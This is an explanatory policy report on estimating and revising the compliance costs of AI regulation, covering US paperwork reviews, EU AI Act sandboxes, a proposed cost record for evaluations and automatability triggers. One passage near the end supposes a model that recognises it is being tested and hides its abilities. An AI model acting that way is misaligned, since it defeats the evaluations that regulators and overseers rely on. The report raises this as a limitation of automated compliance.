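The US Paperwork Reduction Act covers federal forms, surveys and reporting duties that apply to ten or more people or firms. The responsible agency must estimate the "burden hours", the time people will spend on the paperwork, and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Approval lasts at most three years, after which the agency must repeat the process. The agency takes public comments for 60 days. It then sends its request to OMB and takes comments for another 30 days, after which OMB has 30 days to decide (Mechanick, *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, 2025). Including the agency's own preparation, this can take six to nine months, according to Shapiro's *Paperwork Reduction Act Efficiencies* (2018).

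Some renewals do change the estimates. When the IRS sought to renew its income tax return for estates and trusts, it raised the expected number of returns from 3.07 million to 3.24 million and the total cost from $5.5 billion to $6.1 billion. It also lowered the total time slightly, from 31.9 million hours to 31.8 million (*U.S. Income Tax Return for Estates and Trusts*, 2025). These figures imply that the time per return fell by about 6% while the cost per return rose by 5%. Readers could not have seen the fall in hours from the dollar total alone.

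Many renewals get much less scrutiny. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) examined 200 large requests from four agencies. OMB requires agencies to convert people's time into dollars, but they had not done so in 76 of the requests, and OMB approved all 76. One request understated the burden by as much as $270 million because of errors that neither the agency nor OMB caught, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Agencies had consulted the public beyond the official notices for 113 requests, but only six of those consultations concerned the estimated hours.

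Agencies also learn little from the official notices. Mechanick cites a 2012 finding that only 8.7% of active collections had received any comments when agencies last submitted them. The same researcher roughly estimates that OMB improves a few hundred out of a few thousand collections a year and approves many routine renewals unchanged.

Dedicated efforts have cut paperwork more than routine reviews have. In 12 cases that GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2005) examined, the agencies' routine internal reviews did not reduce the burden. The IRS, which had a separate programme for cutting paperwork, reported savings of more than 200 million hours since 2002. Renewals can also help when reviewers look at what the paperwork contains. Mechanick describes a review of truck drivers' inspection reports in which OMB staff noticed that drivers had found no defects in 95% of cases. The agency then stopped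 requiring reports when drivers found no defects.

An estimate can also change because the method changed. GAO reported in 2005 that, in one set of federal figures, re-estimates lowered the total paperwork burden by about 156 million hours, while agencies' efforts to reduce paperwork lowered it by 97 million. A regulator that changes its method should therefore recalculate the old estimate with the new method before comparing the two.

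### Planned reviews, pilots and sandboxes

An ex post review compares a rule's results with the forecast. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the review when the government adopts the rule, and deciding then what to measure, which methods to use and what data to collect. Without such a plan, researchers mostly study industries that already publish detailed figures. US law requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and a bill introduced in 2019 would have made them plan a study of actual costs for every significant rule. Ex post reviews are still infrequent.

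Some official reviews cannot correct a cost forecast because they reuse it. Fraas and colleagues note that EPA's review of the Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990 relied on ex ante estimates of compliance costs. Although the review could show whether the air had improved, it could not show whether the agency had misjudged what firms would spend.

EU laws often contain a review clause, which requires a report on how the law is working. Fewer contain a monitoring clause, which requires someone to collect the data for that report. The European Court of Auditors' *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation* found that EU institutions had no common definitions or drafting guidelines for either kind of clause. The Commission's review of REACH led it to raise its forecast for the last deadline, although the review had to rely on surveys that few companies answered.

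The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that late standards and late national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". It does not state how large the forecasting error was.

A pilot, in which a few firms try out the test before it becomes mandatory, can reveal errors. The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The company and the authority agree on a plan that covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements, according to the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Costs are not on that list, so an authority that wanted to learn about them would have to add them to the plan.

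There seems to be little published evidence on whether pilots or sandboxes have led regulators to change a cost estimate. Their results would need adjusting anyway, because firms that volunteer are probably better prepared than average, and officials answer their questions, which saves them work that other firms will have to pay for.

A US federal agency that wants cost data from AI developers would have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, though a voluntary pilot with nine firms would be too small for the Act to apply. For larger voluntary surveys, the agency could ask OMB to approve a series at once, and OMB would then typically review each survey within ten days. The simplest option may be to include cost reporting in the rule that requires the evaluations, because one 60-day comment period would then cover both.

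### A standard cost record

To get more than the cost of model use, a regulator could require developers and outside testers to fill in the same short record for every evaluation:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Staff time | Hours spent building tests, running them, reading transcripts and writing the report |
| Model use | Tokens, the amount paid and the list price |
| Repeats | Runs planned, completed and discarded |
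| Elapsed days | Days spent waiting for access, testing and reviewing results |
| Findings | Problems found, how serious they were and what the developer changed |
| Earlier spending | What the developer spent on similar tests before the law |

The record lists the cost of building a test separately from the cost of running it because several models can share the building cost. If most of the elapsed days are spent waiting for access to a model, hiring more testers will not help. The evaluation's findings matter because a regulator that looked only at costs would favour the cheapest evaluation, even one that never found anything.

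The regulator should settle the format early, because a shared format is more likely to guide the debate if it exists before each side has produced its own figures. Harrington and Morgenstern describe a proposal for agencies to consult interested parties as soon as an economic analysis begins, and suggest including experts with no stake in the result.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. For example, token counts could reveal how a company's agent works, and the amounts paid could reveal a private discount. The regulator could keep individual records confidential and publish only medians and ranges, but this is not enough when a group is very small. If the median cost for two firms is $120,000 and one of them spent $100,000, it can work out that the other spent $140,000. Publishing figures only for groups of at least five firms would prevent this simple calculation.

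Developers and testers can both gain from exaggerating their hours, so matching reports don't prove that the hours are accurate. The regulator could compare invoices with payments, check token counts against the logs of the company that hosts the model, and inspect timesheets for a random sample of evaluations. Software could recalculate every total to catch arithmetic mistakes like those GAO found. Filling in the record would add $2,000 to the cost of each evaluation if it took ten hours at $200 an hour.

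### A forecast after one year

The invented law from the start covers 600 models, and eight assessors are available to test them. Officials expected each assessor to work on five models at a time and finish them in ten weeks, which makes 25 assessments in a 50-week year. The first year's records show something different:

| | Forecast | First-year records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time at $200 an hour | 400 hours | 500 hours |
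| Model use | 5 runs at $4,000 | 8 runs at $3,000 |
| Unit cost | $100,000 | $124,000 |
| Baseline | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Added cost per model | $60,000 | $72,000 |
| Added cost for 600 models | $36 million | $43.2 million |
| Time per assessment | 10 weeks | 12.5 weeks |
| Assessments per assessor per year | 25 | 20 |
| Time to assess all 600 models | 3 years | 3 years 9 months |

The unit cost rose by 24%, but the added cost rose by only 20% because firms had already been spending more on testing than officials assumed. If the regulator had updated the unit cost but kept the old baseline, it would have reported a 40% increase in the added cost.

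Before publishing the new total, the regulator checks a sample of timesheets and finds that they support 450 hours per assessment, not 500. The unit cost falls to $114,000 and the total added cost to $37.2 million, which is $1.2 million above the forecast. The 11% exaggeration of staff time accounted for five-sixths of the apparent overrun.

However, the assessors did fall behind, finishing 160 models instead of 200. The regulator should also compare the pace in the first half of the year with the pace in the second. If assessments were getting faster, the recent pace would be a better guide than the yearly average. But if the best-prepared firms had gone first, later assessments could take longer.

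If the pace stays at 160 models a year and deadlines are staged for three groups of 200 models, the first group needs three more months, the second six and the third nine. The regulator therefore does not have to give every firm another nine months.

The regulator could also keep the three-year deadline by adding assessors. The existing eight would complete 320 of the remaining 440 assessments in the next two years. If accreditation takes nine months, each new assessor could complete 25 in the 15 months left. Five new assessors would therefore be enough to complete the other 120, provided the regulator began recruiting them immediately.

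### Waiting until AI makes compliance cheap

Lawmakers could tie the start of a duty to its cost instead of choosing a date and correcting it later. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose this in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to be able to do more and more computer-based work. Much of what AI safety laws require is work of this kind, such as running benchmarks, searching a model for weaknesses, writing transparency reports and notifying regulators of incidents. The cost of reaching a given level of safety should therefore fall as AI improves. A duty that would be too expensive for a small company today could be affordable in a few years, so lawmakers could pass it now and have it take effect once AI can do most of the work. O'Keefe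 and Frazier call this condition an automatability trigger.

Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the law covers. The system would have to:

- wrongly flag no more than 1% of models that are not covered, and miss no more than 1% of those that are
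- cost no more than $10,000 per model
- be available to every covered firm on fair terms
- produce a summary that people can easily check

The figures are placeholders for lawmakers to adjust. Such a trigger would limit the cost for every covered firm, whereas thresholds based on computing power mainly exempt the smaller ones. Software companies would also know from it that a market for such tools was coming.

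O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that some costs would remain. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, replace a test that requires human participants or shorten a mandatory waiting period. Firms also lose money when a rule diverts resources from more productive uses, and according to Lawfare, automation might not reduce this cost. The most serious risk is that dangerous abilities arrive before cheap compliance tools do, and the law starts too late.

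The $10,000 limit would be hard to meet for the cyberattack assessments budgeted earlier. Even if AI did all the staff work for free, the low case would still cost $11,000 for model use, computers and security. The high case would cost $274,000, including the human comparison. Falling token prices could soon bring the low case under the limit. But a law with this trigger might never require the high-case assessment, which is needed for the most capable models.

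### Who decides that the condition is met

A commerce secretary who opposed the law could refuse to certify any tool, and one who supported it could certify a weak tool. The rejected start condition for the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems would also have left the decision to the Commission. An independent technical body would be a better certifier, especially if it had to test any tool a company submitted and publish its decision within a set time.

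Even an independent body would struggle to verify the error rates. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the body would have to test it on 299 dangerous models without a miss, and nobody has that many. Testers could create models with known dangerous abilities, but a tool that recognised those might still miss an ability that emerged in ordinary training.

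Firms could also delay the trigger. The developers that the law would cover are among the companies best able to build the tool, and they could keep it for internal use or price it at $11,000. Independent software companies would want a tool certified, since certification would create their market, but they would need access to advanced models. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest giving them early access, subsidised computing and a government promise to buy a working tool. A final date would limit the delay. If the tool did not exist by then, the duty would begin anyway, perhaps with a subsidy for small firms.

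Cheap paperwork doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. An AI agent could turn test results into a well-written report for a few dollars even if the model had recognised the test and hidden its abilities. If every firm used the same approved tool, one flaw in it could affect every evaluation. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI companies can comply at the necessary speed and scale only by using algorithms, but that researchers have yet to specify how those algorithms should work.

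O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators could presume a firm is complying if it properly uses an approved tool. This would give firms more reason to adopt these tools but also to manipulate them, so the proposal would deny the presumption to firms that gave a tool misleading information. Automatability triggers are therefore better suited to documentation and incident reports, where people can check the output against existing records, than to tests used to decide whether a model is dangerous.

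### What it costs to move a date

Correcting an estimate costs little compared with correcting a deadline. According to a 2012 estimate that Mechanick cites, staff time and publication fees for all federal paperwork reviews cost roughly $7 million to $10 million a year. When a deadline moves, much of the cost falls on firms that relied on the original date.

Zawya's *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* reported in July 2025 that a European Commission spokesperson had said the AI Act's timetable would not change. By the time the Commission proposed a delay that November, a 100-person company might already have built a quality management system to meet the original deadline. At the prices in the Commission's 2021 study, the system would have cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to run.

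If the company kept the system running, it would pay €95,200 in running costs during the 16-month extension, before its competitors had to pay anything. Spending the upfront money 16 months early would cost another €21,000 to €35,000 at 8% interest. The total disadvantage is about €116,000 to €130,000, not counting any changes needed to match the final standards. Some of this spending would not be wasted, because a working system may catch faults or attract cautious customers.

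Nobody seems to have measured such losses across the EU. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses unanimously welcomed the extension, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection. Businesses' support suggests that most firms gained more than they lost, but trade associations speak for their members as a whole, and members that were ready early may have been a minority.

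Repeated extensions also give firms more reason to wait. Suppose waiting saves a firm €120,000 if the regulator extends the deadline but costs it €100,000 in rushed work if the deadline holds. The firm should wait if it thinks the chance of an extension is above about 45%. After two or three extensions, many firms could reasonably think so, and their late start would help cause another extension.

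A regulator can reduce this problem by announcing at the start when it will review the deadline, which data it will use and how large a shortfall would justify a change. Firms could then follow the published figures and would have less reason to lobby for more time. Any extension should last only as long as the data support and apply only to the groups that need it, as in the three-, six- and nine-month extensions above.

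The regulator could also compensate firms that met the original date. The invented law requires an assessment every year, so the regulator could postpone these firms' next assessment by the length of the extension. This would cost the government nothing and free assessors to work on the backlog, but the postponement should apply only to models that have not changed significantly.
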